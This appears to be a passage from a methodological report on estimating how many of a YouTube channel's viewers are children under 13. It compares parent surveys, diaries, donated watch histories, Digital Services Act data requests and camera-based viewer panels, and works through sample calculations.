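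These figures describe children just before the pandemic. In late 2025, the research company Precisify surveyed 2,000 American children aged 2 to 12 and their parents. YouTube was the most popular place to watch creators in every demographic group, according to EMARKETER's *When kids want to watch their favorite creators, they go to YouTube*.

Neither survey can show what share of a channel's viewers are children, because neither includes adults who live without children. Suppose children under 13 are 15% of a population and 30% of them watch a channel. If 5% of everyone else watches it too, children make up 51% of its viewers. If 10% of everyone else watches, they make up 35%. A survey of families would find 30% in both cases.

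Parents may also have forgotten what their children watched, or never seen it. In the 2020 survey, 46% of children aged 2 to 4 and 67% of those aged 5 to 8 had their own phone or tablet. A diary relies less on memory, because the parent records the channel and everyone present during each session. It doesn't help when a child watches alone in another room, and some families may tire of it and stop after a few days.

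### Viewing histories that users donate

A viewing history doesn't depend on anyone's memory or diligence. For a second study, Common Sense Media and the University of Michigan asked parents from the survey to open the history page of the main YouTube site and copy the last ten videos their child had watched. Nearly 200 parents, about 14% of those surveyed, did so.

The researchers then examined the videos and found that 45% featured or promoted products for children to buy, and that one in five contained advertisements unsuitable for the child's age. The study addressed the same concern as Araújo and colleagues, but used videos that parents said their children had watched, so the researchers did not have to estimate ages from faces.

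The small share of parents who took part is a weakness, because those willing to share a viewing history may supervise their children more closely than other parents do. Of the participants, 63% said they monitored their child's use of the main YouTube site "very much". Parents could also leave out embarrassing videos. The study excluded YouTube Kids, so the videos it collected were probably less suitable for young children than a full record would have been.

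A watch history covers everyone who uses the account, so a parent has to say which videos the child watched. The donor may also hand over a partner's or teenager's viewing without asking them. Researchers can limit this by asking only whether the channels they are studying appear in the history. But 200 families with ten videos each will include few viewers of any one channel, so this design is better for describing what children watch than for measuring a channel's audience.

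### Requests under the Digital Services Act

YouTube's internal data cover far more people than any group of volunteers. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request such data from the largest platforms. They apply to the platform itself for public data. For non-public data, a national regulator first vets the researchers and then makes the request on their behalf, as Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, explains in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). It handles requests to platforms established in Ireland, including YouTube.

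The research must help to explain risks to society in the EU, and the researchers must publish the results free of charge. Risks to minors count, so a study of under-13s on YouTube could qualify. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises further conditions from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Applicants must work at academic institutions, though not necessarily in the EU, and be free of commercial interests, which rules out advertising agencies. They also need a data protection assessment and strict security.

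The EU's data access scheme for vetted researchers has yet to deliver data. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said on 16 September that they had not approved any. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application site opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that it had been rejected. Its members describe the rejection in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed*.

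The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, points out that applicants also have to specify the data they want without knowing what the platform collects. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller considers these superficial so far. A study of children could ask for totals by channel, such as the number of viewers on supervised accounts and the amount of viewing in YouTube Kids. Totals would be less intrusive than individual records and should be easier to justify, but they would still count a child using a parent's account as an adult.

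### Panels that film the viewers

In some paid panels, members agree to be filmed while they watch. Software then detects who is in front of the screen and may estimate their age and gender. This method analyzes the faces of actual viewers, including those who never comment, and the images are always current.

A panel company can also ask for every member's date of birth when a household joins. The software then only has to work out which member is watching, so it doesn't matter if a 12-year-old looks 14. But this is face recognition, so in Europe the GDPR's rules for sensitive data apply, which usually means explicit consent. The company also needs a way to deal with visitors, such as a child's friends, who haven't given consent.

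If the software estimates ages instead, NIST's results for border webcams are a useful independent guide, though they varied widely between programs. Estimating age is probably harder in a living room, where viewers lie down, turn away and sit in the dark.

NIST's tests do not cover the other mistakes a panel's software can make, such as missing a small child behind a cushion, confusing two sisters, or counting someone who is in the room but looking at a phone. Before buying panel data, a researcher should ask how often the software makes each mistake with children, as measured by an outside auditor who compared its results with a random sample of recordings.

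Even perfect software cannot make up for a small panel. In a panel of 5,000 households, only 50 represent the audience of a channel that reaches 1% of them. Families who accept a camera in the living room may also differ from those who refuse.

### What share of a children's channel's viewers is under 13?

To find out who watches a channel, the researcher first has to define a viewer. A viewer could be defined as anyone in one country who watched at least part of one of the channel's videos in the past week, including a child watching on a parent's phone.

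Comments on these videos are closed, so there are no commenters' profile pictures to study, and neither the owner's age report nor YouTube's age model identifies under-13s as a separate group. A Digital Services Act request might eventually provide useful totals, but regulators have not yet released such data to anyone, so a researcher cannot plan a study around it.

The best choice for a popular channel is a random survey of households with and without children. One adult in each household gives everyone's age and says who watched the channel. Suppose the survey covers 8,000 people, 2,000 of them under 13, and that 240 of the children and 160 of the older people watched. Children then make up 60% of the 400 viewers. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, before allowing for household members often watching together.

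The researcher should also check the parents' answers by asking a random subset of the families to keep a diary during the week the survey asks about. Suppose the diaries confirm 90% of the children reported as viewers, but show that 5% of the other children also watched. The corrected number of child viewers is:

(240 × 0.90) + (1,760 × 0.05) = 304

If the answers about older people were right, children make up 304 of 464 viewers, or 66%. A small rate of missed viewing raises this share noticeably because it applies to the many children whom parents did not report as viewers.

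If the channel's owner cooperates, the share of views from the YouTube Kids app provides another check. Suppose a survey finds that only 10% of viewers are under 13, but 40% of the channel's views come from the app. If only children use the app, they must average at least six times as many views each as older viewers. Toddlers who replay the same song could watch that much, but the difference is also a reason to look for child viewers whom the survey missed.

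A survey works less well for a small channel. If only 1% of people watch it, the same 8,000 people will include about 80 viewers, and the margin of error grows to 11 points. Unless the researcher can afford a much larger survey, the YouTube Kids share may be the best available figure, reported as a rough minimum for children's share of views rather than of viewers.
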